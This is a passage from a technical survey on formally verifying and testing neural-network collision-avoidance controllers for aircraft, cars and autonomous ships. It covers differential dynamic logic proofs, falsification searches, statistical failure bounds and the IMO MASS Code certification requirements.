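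A pilot who reacts up to three seconds late can cause a different failure. For example, VerticalCAS may advise descending while the pilot is still following earlier advice to climb and passes above the other aircraft. The system then switches to advising a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft nearly collide. Limiting the system to one reversal restored the proof. With position errors of up to 5 per cent, HorizontalCAS could also keep reversing its advice, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify that system.

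### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks whose individual decisions Katz and colleagues had checked. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them, so the number of possible inputs is finite. A program can then run the network on every one, whatever the network's size or structure.

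Their search starts from the near collisions:

1. The program divides all possible near collisions into small sets.
2. For each set and each possible last piece of advice, it calculates exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. It keeps only the earlier states in which the network would have given that advice.
4. It repeats this until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the range at which the system is active.

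If the program traces every set back until no earlier states remain, no encounter that begins outside the system's range can end in a near collision. If it finds a path that leads back beyond that range, it replays the path without rounding. If the original networks avoid the near collision in the replay, the program repeats the search with a finer grid.

Bak and Tran chose assumptions that favour the system. The other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft follows all advice exactly and at once. Even so, the program usually needed less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks let the aircraft nearly collide. In one, the own aircraft was already moving away from the path of an aircraft behind it when the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn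 a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the measured direction of the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but far apart as network inputs.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Under the same assumptions, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced 17 near collisions on average when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When their relative altitude was changing, most batches produced none. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches at the same altitude, and in every near collision the other aircraft flew at more than 900 feet per second. The backward search found a near collision with the other aircraft flying at 390 feet per second.

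The method produced a proof for fast aircraft. For own-aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the program checked 3.7 million sets in 32 minutes and found no path to a near collision. At 964 feet per second, it found a counterexample in the original networks.

This proof covers the networks with rounding. Bak and Tran suggest that a certified system could keep rounding during operation, usually with a small loss of performance. Their program checks for near collisions only once per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,100 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

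### Proving a whole class of controllers safe

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that most closed-loop tools cover only a fixed period, usually seconds rather than minutes or hours. They point out that the safety of a car's cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip.

Differential dynamic logic can express safety for unlimited time. It extends ordinary logic with programs that combine computer instructions and differential equations. A typical safety statement has the form

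start ⟹ [(control ; motion)*] safe

The semicolon means "followed by", the star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the start condition holds, the system is safe after any number of control cycles. The motion may end at any moment before the next decision is due, so the formula also covers the time between decisions.

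The proof uses induction. It needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, implies safety and stays true through every control cycle. If no single cycle can make the invariant false, it holds for a voyage of any length.

The control part of the formula can describe a class of controllers, such as all those that accelerate only when a certain condition holds. A person typically supplies the invariant and guides the proof in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for this logic, which checks the steps.

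### A braking distance that always remains sufficient

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use an invariant based on braking distances for a car that follows another in a single lane. Let g be the gap between the cars, v the speed of the own car and w the speed of the car in front. The own car can always brake with a deceleration of at least b, and the car in front never brakes harder than B, where B is at least as large as b. Then

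S = g + w²/(2B) − v²/(2b)

is the gap that would remain if both cars now braked to a stop, the front car as hard as it can and the own car with only its guaranteed deceleration. The invariant is that g is not negative and S is positive.

Braking preserves this invariant. If the own car has acceleration a and the front car has acceleration c, S changes at the rate

dS/dt = w(1 + c/B) − v(1 + a/b)

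The first term is never negative, because c is never below −B. If the own car brakes with at least b, then 1 + a/b is zero or negative, so S cannot fall. The gap cannot close either. If g reached zero while S was still positive, v²/b would be less than w²/B, so the own car would be slower than the front car and the gap would be growing. This proof uses only rates of change and does not require solving the equations of motion.

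If the own car doesn't brake, it may have to keep its chosen acceleration a for up to T seconds, until the next decision. Unless it stops within that time, this reduces S by at most

(1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2)

The controller may choose a if S is larger than this amount, because the car can then still brake safely at the next decision. For two cars at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with T = 1 second and B = 5 metres per second squared, the gap must exceed these values:

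| Choice | If b = 3 m/s² | If b = 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 60 m | 0 m |
| Keep speed | 90 m | 30 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 147 m | 65 m |

The assumption about the brakes therefore matters a great deal. The reaction time matters too, because the car would need 120 metres instead of 90 to keep its speed if T = 2 seconds and b = 3.

### Keeping a network within the class

The ModelPlex method turns the proved class of controllers into a formula that relates the state before a decision to the command chosen. A guard can check this formula while the vehicle is moving and replace a forbidden command with the fallback. In Fulton and Platzer's method, the guard instead chooses the permitted command that the network ranks highest. According to Prebet and colleagues, Fulton and Platzer's method checks commands only while the surroundings behave as modelled.

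Teuber and colleagues instead verify the network in advance. If J is the invariant, C is the formula for permitted commands and N is the network, they check that

J(x) ⟹ C(x, N(x))

for every state x. They prove that if this holds, the network and the vehicle together remain safe for unlimited time. The network verifier still examines only single decisions, as it does for an isolated network, but the induction proof extends the result to any sequence of them.

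These formulas contain terms such as v², but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program, N³V, that approximates each curve with straight pieces and passes the resulting linear conditions to a standard verifier. N³V then checks every apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

They tested a larger set of VerticalCAS networks, each with 270 neurons, against a class of manoeuvres that other researchers had already proved safe in this logic. They excluded the advice "clear of conflict" and considered only cases where the other aircraft was in level flight. Of the eight networks, one for each previous piece of advice, two passed, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check, because the approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

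The other six networks failed. In one counterexample, the previous advice was to climb, but the network then advised a descent that led to a near collision six seconds later. For each failing network, the program listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, even the two networks that had passed produced counterexamples.

This does not contradict the earlier proof for VerticalCAS by Julian and Kochenderfer. They analysed smaller networks and assumed that the system had given advice from the start of the encounter. Teuber and colleagues checked every state from which safety was still possible, including some that an aircraft following the network from the start might never reach.

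### A learned car on a highway

The proof by Prebet and colleagues answers a case study set for the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a neural network drives a simulated car on a highway. Their theorem states that if the cars start at least one car length apart with a positive S, they remain at least one car length apart (measured between their centres) after any number of control cycles. It rests on these assumptions:

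- The road is a single straight lane, and neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit.
- The own car makes a decision at least every T seconds, though the intervals may vary. The other car may change its acceleration at any time.
- The own car's brakes always deliver at least b, and the other car's never deliver more than B.
- The controller knows both positions and speeds exactly.

A second formula covers a car approaching from behind, where the controlled car's fallback is to accelerate. T, b and B are symbols in the proofs, so the proofs hold for any values that satisfy the assumptions. The proof for following another car has about 21,000 steps, and KeYmaera X completes it in 15 seconds.

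Prebet and colleagues then compared the written specification with the simulator supplied for the case study, and found that the two described different cars:

| Specification | Simulator |
|---|---|
| "Brake" slows the car | In the supplied controllers, "brake" only lowers a target speed, so a car at 10 m/s whose target falls from 20 to 15 m/s speeds up |
| Braking strength may vary | The car always brakes at full strength |
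| The front car may brake hard at any time | The front car rarely brakes hard |
| Speeds stay within fixed limits | Speeds sometimes leave these limits |
| Motion is continuous | Motion advances in time steps, which can create false crashes |

Because of the first mismatch, the theorem did not apply to the supplied controllers. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose outputs directly make the car brake, keep its speed or accelerate. The verifier found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs in 3.6 hours. They simulated encounters from these regions and got 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. They got 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

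The network had seldom been trained on cases where the front car braked hard. In 1,000 random tests in which the front car braked hard and the own car could brake only at its guaranteed rate, the own car crashed 996 times. With either type of run-time guard, it never crashed, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. Using Fulton and Platzer's method, however, required weakening its check of the surroundings. The simulator departed from the model so often that the full check would have switched the guard off in most states. The theorem applies to these runs only as far as the simulator matches the model, so the absence of crashes is partly an experimental result.

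A second network was trained with cars that braked hard more often, and most of its training encounters started from states in which a crash was avoidable. Full braking strength was also assumed. This network had no crashes in 1,000 random tests with a hard-braking front car, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car. These totals are not crash rates, because the simulations started only from regions the verifier had identified as unsafe.

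In 221 of these simulated encounters, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, although the theorem rules this out. The cause was the simulator's coarse time steps. With finer steps, the emergency stop no longer led to a crash, but in almost all of these encounters the network's own choice still did. Neither network passed verification, so the study proves that the class of controllers is safe, but not that a learned controller is safe without a guard.

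### What a ship would need

A limited search found no proof of this kind, published up to 2026, for a ship with a learned controller, though one may exist. The closest work it found, *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles* (Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020), uses the theorem prover Isabelle to apply the rules of differential dynamic logic to an uncrewed survey boat. The boat's controller is hand-written, the obstacles do not move, and the model leaves out wind and water resistance.

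Foster and colleagues prove, for example, that the boat slows down and enters a "high caution" mode when an obstacle is near. In their simplified model as printed, the boat does this even on a collision course, because the high-caution command overrides the earlier command to enter collision-avoidance mode. They do not specify how the boat behaves in collision-avoidance mode, so they do not prove that it avoids collisions.

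A proof for a ship would first need an invariant. For one ship following another along a straight channel, the car's formula would work. Suppose the own ship travels at 7 metres per second and the ship in front at 6, both can slow down at 0.045 metres per second squared, and the own ship decides every ten seconds. The own ship can keep its speed for another ten seconds only if the gap is at least about 214 metres, which is about 390 metres between the ships' centres if each is 175 metres long. Krasowski and Althoff's emergency test triggers at about 1,080 metres in this situation. It is much more cautious because it leaves out the own ship's ability to slow down.

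On the open sea, stopping may not end the danger, so the invariant would have to describe every situation from which the own ship can still escape. The proof would also have to assume a lower maximum speed for the other ship, which can outrun the own ship in Krasowski and Althoff's model. The proof could assume that the other ship follows the COLREGs, but then it would not cover a ship that breaks them.

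The model would also need to include sideways drift and slow steering. If the ship responds late to the rudder, the controller could reverse a turn before the ship has completed it, which is the same kind of problem that a late pilot can cause. The logic can treat wind as an opponent that pushes the vehicle in the worst direction. Teuber and colleagues used this approach to verify a learned controller that steers an airship. The controller performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

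The class of permitted commands would also have to include the duties under the COLREGs. The model would have to record the encounter's history, as would a shield for the crossing rule R3. The car model already has a clock that measures the time since the last decision, so the logic can express such conditions.

Finally, a verifier would have to show that the network stays within this class. The main difficulty is again the ship network's 27 inputs rather than its size. The aircraft tests by Teuber and colleagues varied only three inputs, and in the worst case the computation needed for their exact check grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. A designer who wanted such a proof would probably have to give the network far fewer inputs from the start.

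## What do testing and certification add where there is no complete proof?

Where no proof covers the whole voyage, confidence in a learned ship controller has to come partly from tests. Krasowski and Althoff, for example, rely on simulation, not their theorems, to show that the emergency manoeuvre works. A tester can search for encounters in which the controller fails, or run random encounters to estimate how often it fails. Certifiers then have to decide how much of this evidence is enough.

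### Searching for a violation

Falsification is a directed search for a scenario in which the system violates its specification. A program simulates an encounter and computes the robustness value, which is negative if the ship broke the rule. To minimise this value, the program repeatedly changes the encounter within limits set by the tester and keeps the changes that lower the value. It stops when the value falls below zero.

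Suppose an imaginary controller begins its turn to starboard when the other ship is 2,800 metres away, and turns at one degree per second until it has turned by 40 degrees. The two ships are crossing at right angles, with the own ship travelling at 6 metres per second. The crossing rule R3 requires a turn of 20 degrees within 130 seconds of the start of the crossing, which is 420 seconds before the predicted collision. The search varies the other ship's speed:

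| Other ship's speed | Own ship starts to turn after | Turn completed by 130 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 90 s | 40° | +20° |
| 6.5 m/s | 103 s | 27° | +7° |
| 7 m/s | 116 s | 14° | −6° |

A faster ship is further away when the crossing begins, so the controller waits too long. With only a pass or fail verdict, the first two runs would look the same, and the program would have no basis for choosing between a higher and a lower speed. The robustness value shows that a higher speed brings the controller closer to a violation.

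The program only has to run the controller, so the size and structure of the neural network do not matter. The tester does not need to know the ship's equations of motion, as long as a simulator can produce the trajectory.

### An opponent that has to obey the rules

Müller and colleagues use falsification to generate training encounters for a learned ship controller. Their search program steers the other ship for 20 minutes. It chooses an acceleration and a change in turning rate at each of 80 time steps, so each encounter involves up to 160 numbers.

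The other ship must also follow the rules, because otherwise the search would soon find collisions that no controller could prevent. When the other ship is the stand-on vessel, the program overrides the search and makes that ship hold its course and speed. In a lasting head-on encounter, the program makes the other ship turn about 20 degrees to starboard, hold the new course and then return to the old one, with 75 seconds for each stage.

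This restriction makes it more likely that a violation was caused by the learned policy, but it also leaves out some dangerous encounters. The search tests only the three rules for giving way, so it never tests what the own ship does as the stand-on vessel when the other ship fails to give way. Krasowski and Althoff's tests with ships on fixed tracks did include such cases.

The search also has to deal with encounters that satisfy a rule only because it never applied. Müller and colleagues give it a score with two cases:

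- If no duty arose, the score is M plus the margin by which the encounter failed to trigger the rule, where M is a very large number.
- If a duty arose, the score is the margin by which the own ship fulfilled it.

Suppose M is 1,000,000 and the ships miss a crossing encounter by 40 seconds (margins are converted into seconds). The score is 1,000,040, and the program lowers it by steering the other ship closer to a crossing. Once the crossing rule applies, M is no longer added and the score might drop to 15. The program then searches for a crossing that the own ship handles worse, until the score is negative.

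Müller and colleagues compare three standard methods for choosing the next encounter to try:

- *CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones.
- *Particle swarm optimisation* moves a group of candidates through the search space. Each is drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point the group has found.
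- *Simulated annealing* changes a candidate at random and sometimes accepts a worse result, less and less often as the search goes on, which helps it to leave dead ends.

### Does training on failures help?

In each round of training, the program sets up 16 new starting situations and simulates up to 320 versions of each to search for a violation. The resulting encounters replace the oldest ones in a pool of 1,024, and the policy trains on encounters from this pool. The search always targets the current policy, so it can find new weaknesses as the old ones disappear.

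Müller and colleagues trained ten policies with each search method, and ten more on random encounters. They then tested all of them on 10,000 random encounters and on 10,000 encounters taken from the pools. The ranges cover the averages for the three search methods:

| | Ordinary training | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| **Random encounters** | | |
| A duty to give way arose | 21.0% | 33.1 to 37.6% |
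| Complied when a duty arose | 78.3% | 89.2 to 90.0% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3 to 46.7% |
| **Encounters from the search** | | |
| A duty to give way arose | 66.1% | 47.1 to 49.8% |
| Complied when a duty arose | 35.9% | 71.7 to 73.3% |

All three search methods gave similar results, so the training encounters seem to matter more than the method used to find them. The ordinary policies' margins clustered around −20 seconds, which Müller and colleagues trace to encounters where the ship headed for its goal without attempting a manoeuvre. At the ship's maximum turning rate, a missing turn of 20 degrees corresponds to about −23 seconds.

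The improvement on random encounters is smaller than it appears in the table. Ships trained with falsification more often had a duty to give way, so they had more opportunities to violate it. The share of all random encounters with a violation fell only from 4.3 per cent to between 3.4 and 3.7 per cent. The ships trained with falsification also reached their goals much less often. Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal, and observe that the ships make larger evasive manoeuvres.

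The second test favours the policies trained with falsification, because its encounters come from their training pools. But there were thirty such policies, so only about one encounter in thirty came from any one policy's pool. Even on these encounters, the policies trained with falsification broke the rule in more than a quarter of the cases where it applied. Müller and colleagues recommend adding a guard if compliance has to be certain, and suggest a provably safe fallback controller.

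### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation does not show that the controller is safe. Trying two values for each of the 160 numbers would take about 10⁴⁸ simulations, and this search stops after 320. The search moves towards lower robustness values, so it can settle where every small change makes the encounter safer, even though a violation exists elsewhere. It can also miss a failure that occurs only in a very narrow range of encounters, because the robustness value may not fall in the neighbouring ones.

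For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Bak and Tran's backward search quickly found near collisions that random simulation mostly missed. Their search can end in a proof, but optimisation over sample encounters has no end point, so a tester can only report how much effort went into it.

If the search finds a violation, the tester can replay it, look for the cause and add it to a permanent set of tests. Whether the same violation would happen at sea depends on how well the simulator represents the real ship.

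### What a series of clean trials shows

Falsification deliberately picks bad encounters, so it cannot show how often a controller fails. The 35.9 per cent compliance of the ordinary policies on such encounters is therefore not an estimate of their compliance at sea. To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs encounters drawn at random from the traffic in question.

If the controller collides with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5 per cent:

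(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, a clean series of this length would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Trials without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 49 | 5.9% |
| 600 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The first two rows match the number of encounters in Krasowski and Althoff's tests, 49 from recorded traffic and 600 constructed ones. A collision rate of 0.5 per cent per encounter would be alarming at sea, because a ship with 100 such encounters a year would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one collision in that year. The guarded ship may be far safer than that, but 600 trials without a collision are too few to show it.

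Ten separately trained policies each went through these 600 encounters, but the 6,000 runs are not independent trials. An encounter that is easy for one policy is probably easy for another trained in the same way, so repeating it with another policy adds less information than a new encounter would. The 49 recorded cases may not be fully independent either, since they come from a single month in the same three sea areas.

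The bound also applies only to encounters from the same generator as the test encounters. These involve two fairly slow ships, one on a nearly straight track, so the 0.5 per cent bound does not apply to a fast ferry, a ship that turns unexpectedly or an encounter among three ships. More trials from the same generator would not extend the bound to those cases.

The count is also valid only if the controller does not change once the test begins. Suppose an engineer finds one collision in the 600 encounters, retrains the network and repeats the same encounters until none ends in a collision. The engineer has then fitted the controller to those encounters and needs new ones to estimate its collision rate. If the engineer instead reports the first series, with its single collision, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.8 per cent.

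Testers can sometimes combine a search with statistics by making dangerous encounters more common in the test and correcting for it afterwards. For example, if the test contains 100 times as many sharp turns as real traffic, each failure involving a sharp turn counts as one hundredth of a failure. This works only if the tester knows how common each kind of encounter is at sea, and records are thinnest for rare encounters.

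### How DNV tests a collision-avoidance system

Classification societies set technical standards for ships and inspect them, often on behalf of the country whose flag the ship flies. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, describe how the classification society DNV, where they work, approaches the testing of autonomous navigation. Its prototype, first described in 2020, is an automated loop:

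1. A scenario manager chooses the positions, courses and speeds of the ships, along with the weather and sea conditions.
2. A simulator runs the navigation system in this encounter.
3. An evaluation program scores the result against the COLREGs and other requirements.
4. A search method uses the scores to choose new encounters where the system performed poorly.

Certification testing is falsification applied to a finished product. An outside tester may treat the system as a black box and judge only its behaviour, so the same procedure works for a neural network and a hand-written program.

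The hard part of testing is deciding when to stop. Vasanthan and colleagues cite earlier DNV work that sorts scenarios by how often they occur. Testing must first uncover the problems a ship would meet within months, then continue towards those it might meet once in a hundred years, until the remaining risk is acceptable. But the tester has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the rarest scenarios are the hardest to list.

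The scores also depend on the formulas used to calculate them. Pedersen and colleagues scored two manoeuvres in their three-ship encounter, where the own ship had to turn for one ship and hold its course for the other. The own ship was 150 metres long. The other two were 100 metres long and took no evasive action.

Negative scores mean violations:

| Rule | Starboard turn: head-on ship | Starboard turn: crossing ship | Full circle, then turn: head-on ship | Full circle, then turn: crossing ship |
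|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, responsibility | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8, action to avoid collision | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 14, head-on | 0.86 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 15, crossing | – | −0.13 | – | 0.01 |
| 17, stand-on vessel | – | −1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The immediate turn took the own ship close behind the crossing ship and broke four rules. The full circle passed every check, but two of its scores were only 0.01, and those checks would have failed if the safety regions around the ships had been slightly larger. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the size and shape of these regions. The simulation shows that the scoring program can tell manoeuvres apart in a difficult encounter, but not whether any particular navigation system is safe.

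Vasanthan and colleagues want human testers to stay involved, because testers know informal expectations that are missing from the specification. In their view, testers should set up the automated tests, check individual results and add cases from real accidents. A tester could, for example, question the full circle despite its scores.

### As safe as a conventional ship

Certifiers need a standard for judging the results. Vasanthan and colleagues explain that the IMO uses an equivalence principle, which requires an alternative design to be at least as safe as a conventional one. Guidelines from the classification societies DNV (2021), Bureau Veritas (2019) and Korean Register (2024) adopt the same principle.

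This principle is hard to apply to navigation because nobody has a good measurement of how safely human officers avoid collisions. Without one, a tester cannot tell whether an upper bound of 0.5 per cent, or even 0.001 per cent, is low enough. An autonomous ship may also create new risks. If it reacts to a collision course differently from a human officer, it may confuse the other ship's crew even when its own manoeuvre is safe.

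*Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance in autonomous surface vessels* (Costello and Xu, 2023) describes a related problem in the U.S. Navy. The Navy tests a new ship against objective standards, such as holding 32 knots for five minutes in a given sea state, but it qualifies the captain largely by judgement. A commanding officer typically has about 15 years of service, including at least 60 months on surface ships, and must pass an oral examination before senior officers. A controller that replaces the captain takes over decisions that the Navy has never certified by measurement.

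Costello and Xu propose to certify one task at a time, beginning with collision avoidance between two ships in open water and good visibility. They turn the COLREGs into a specification, check it with formal methods and derive a protocol for programmers to follow. Much like a guard, the protocol lets the controller act freely until the COLREGs require a particular action. They tested the protocol on scenarios used to certify human officers, and conclude that it would have prevented a recent fatal collision involving a Navy ship. One accident is weak evidence, especially because they already knew what had gone wrong. The more useful idea is that a certifier can combine a formal check of the rules with tests of the ship, rather than rely on tests alone.

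### What the international code requires

The first worldwide rules for autonomous ships are in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026, and it has applied as a voluntary code since 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including those with a crew on board. Its general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

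The code sets goals and leaves the technology open. Several of its requirements bear directly on a learned navigation system:

- The designers must define the conditions under which the system can operate safely, and the system should detect whether it is operating within them.
- If the ship leaves its permitted operating conditions, it must enter a predefined fallback state that avoids harm to people and other ships.
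- A human master remains responsible for the ship and must have the means to intervene.
- The software should be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes".
- The ship must record its automated decisions in enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct them.

The fallback requirement is relevant to a weakness in Krasowski and Althoff's controller, its unverified emergency manoeuvre. The code requires designers to define fallback states and demonstrate that they work, but it does not specify a state in which a ship remains safe from all other traffic. Explainability is another difficulty, because a record of the network's inputs and outputs shows what the network did but not why.

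For collision avoidance, the code relies on existing law. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that the February 2026 draft incorporated the COLREGs by reference and required the navigation system to continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation. The draft did not yet require the system to interpret sound signals or radio calls, which most autonomous navigation systems cannot do. It thus did not supply the numbers that formal rules need, such as how soon a ship must give way.

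The code defines verification differently from a mathematician, as "testing and evaluation" to prove that a system meets its technical requirements at a particular stage of development. Validation is testing and evaluation to prove that the system is safe and dependable in real operation. The chapters on system design and software call for simulation and for tests of components, their integration and the whole system, but do not mention formal proof. The approval process allows "other verification and validation methods" alongside testing and simulation, so a shipbuilder could submit a proof as part of the evidence.

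Approval begins with a preliminary design and a plan for verification and validation. Once the individual systems have passed their tests, the flag state may issue a provisional certificate for full-scale trials, limited to a particular period and area. After final approval, regular surveys check that the ship still complies.

A learned controller may change after approval because its developers retrain it or because it keeps learning in service. Vasanthan and colleagues warned in 2025 that existing rules did not explicitly require new software tests after an update. The code partly closes this gap by requiring an additional survey after major modifications, which may include updates that affect a software system's stability. It also requires a new risk assessment for the affected part if a change alters the ship's approved way of operating. The code does not say how much retraining counts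 as major, although even brief retraining can alter a neural network's behaviour in encounters that the new training data did not include.

Aviation has more detailed guidance. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the training data, the training process and the behaviour of the finished model. EASA treats formal methods as one possible source of this evidence. The paper covers only models that stop learning before approval. It is guidance for applicants and does not by itself make a learned collision-avoidance system acceptable for flight.

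### The way to a binding code

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) sets out the next steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee sets up a working group on an "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | IMO develops the binding code from the voluntary one and the experience gained |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the binding code |
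| 1 January 2032 | The binding code enters into force |

IMO's timetable schedules the drafting of a mandatory code for 2028, although The Maritime Executive gave that year as the earliest date for the code itself.

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), the committee is expected to settle a framework at its December session for submitting and analysing data on how the code works in practice, and for identifying needed amendments. This framework will determine what evidence governments collect. If they report only accidents and completed voyages, the data will provide little information about rare encounters, because few such ships are in service. Records of near misses, every switch to a fallback state and every human intervention would provide much more from the same number of voyages.

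## Why is a comprehensive proof so hard to give for a complex learning system?

A shipbuilder could submit a proof under the MASS Code, but no complete proof seems to exist for a learned ship controller. The most complete proofs cover either two aircraft on restricted courses or a class of controllers for two cars in a single lane. Extending them to a ship in real traffic raises problems of computation, modelling, perception and software, and progress on one of these does little to solve the others.

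### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, because they can imitate any program. For example, a system can store two whole numbers, m and n, as the continuous quantities x = 1/2ᵐ and y = 1/2ⁿ. It adds 1 to m by halving x, subtracts 1 by doubling x, and tests whether m is zero by checking whether x equals 1. Two such counters and a finite list of switching rules are enough to carry out any computation.

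Now suppose the system enters an unsafe state exactly when the computation stops. A verifier that always gave the right answer for hybrid systems could then decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. The question of which states a hybrid system can reach is therefore undecidable in general.

This result rules out a universal method, but a proof for a particular ship may still exist. The imitation needs unlimited precision, and even the smallest wave would blur the difference between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹. A sound tool for general hybrid systems must sometimes run forever or stop without an answer. The proofs for cars and aircraft succeeded because a person supplied an invariant, or because the set of reachable cells happened to stop growing.

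Even when a program can find the answer, the cost may be too high. As with shields, it grows steeply with the number of state variables. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* describes its own vessel by six numbers (two for position and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate) and every other ship by four. Only relative positions matter for a collision, which saves two numbers. If a program divides the range of each number into 50 intervals and checks a billion cells per second, one pass over all the cells takes this long:

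| Other ships | State variables | Cells | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 × 10¹³ | 11 hours |
| 2 | 12 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 7,700 years |
| 3 | 16 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 48 billion years |

Some policies, including the one Cui and colleagues tested at sea, keep a memory of past observations, and this memory becomes part of the system's state. A memory of 64 numbers adds 64 state variables.

A program can avoid the grid by tracking one simple shape, such as a box, that encloses all the reachable states. The amount of computation then grows far more slowly. But the over-approximation is looser, and after enough steps it may overlap the other ship and make the proof fail.

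### Does the model contain the real ship?

A proof applies only to the ship described by the equations. A real ship drifts with wind and current, turns and stops differently when heavily loaded, and may lose its rudder or engine. An engineer can allow for drift by including in the model an unknown disturbance that stays within a fixed limit. Conformance testing then checks whether the real ship's recorded behaviour falls within the range the model allows.

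For example, suppose the model predicts that a ship moving at 6 metres per second will be 360 metres further on after 60 seconds, and allows a drift of up to 0.4 metres per second in any direction. The reachable set after 60 seconds is a disc with a radius of 24 metres around the predicted point. In three trials, the real ship ends up 12, 21 and 30 metres from that point. The third result lies outside the disc, so the model does not conform. With a drift limit of 0.5 metres per second, the radius is 30 metres and the disc contains all three results. The program must repeat this comparison for every recorded moment, because a ship can leave the reachable set and return to it.

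The larger limit makes the guard more cautious. After 180 seconds, drift alone now adds 90 metres to the uncertainty about the own ship's position. The engineer also has to repeat the safety proof with the new model, and the proof may fail because some manoeuvres that were safe in the old model may not be safe in the new one.

Conformance testing can refute a model but cannot prove it right, since the ship may meet a stronger current on its next voyage. The evidence is statistical, and its strength is calculated with the same formula as for a series of trials without failures. If the engineer sets the drift limit at the largest value in 600 independent recordings, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.5 per cent of similar runs will exceed it. Recordings of a half-empty ship in summer are weak evidence of how a full one will drift in a winter storm.

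Some faults are too severe to include as disturbances. If the model allowed the rudder to jam at any moment, the ship would have to stay far enough from all traffic to circle without hitting anyone. Engineers usually handle such faults outside the proof by estimating how often they occur. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the calculation for redundant parts. If each of two independent steering systems fails on one voyage in 10,000, both fail on one in 100 million. The calculation does not hold if both systems depend on the same power supply.

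Dalrymple and colleagues also give a rule for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps guarantees safety in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A ship that decides every ten seconds makes 86,400 decisions on a ten-day voyage. Even if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe voyage is only about 92 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, because most errors in the model do not lead to a collision.

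### No formula for a ship in a camera image

Guards rely on accurate information about the other ship's position, which on an autonomous ship may itself come from a neural network. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, list day and night cameras and laser scanners among the usual sensors, with neural networks to recognise objects.

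To verify such a network, someone would have to specify which images contain a ship. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, and no known formula separates the images with a ship from those without. A proof of local robustness to small pixel changes covers some sensor noise, but not fog, spray on the lens or a dark hull against a dark coast.

Some researchers replace the camera with a second network that generates images from a few numbers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The verifier can then check both networks together for every distance in a range. This makes it precise what must be proved, but the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce.

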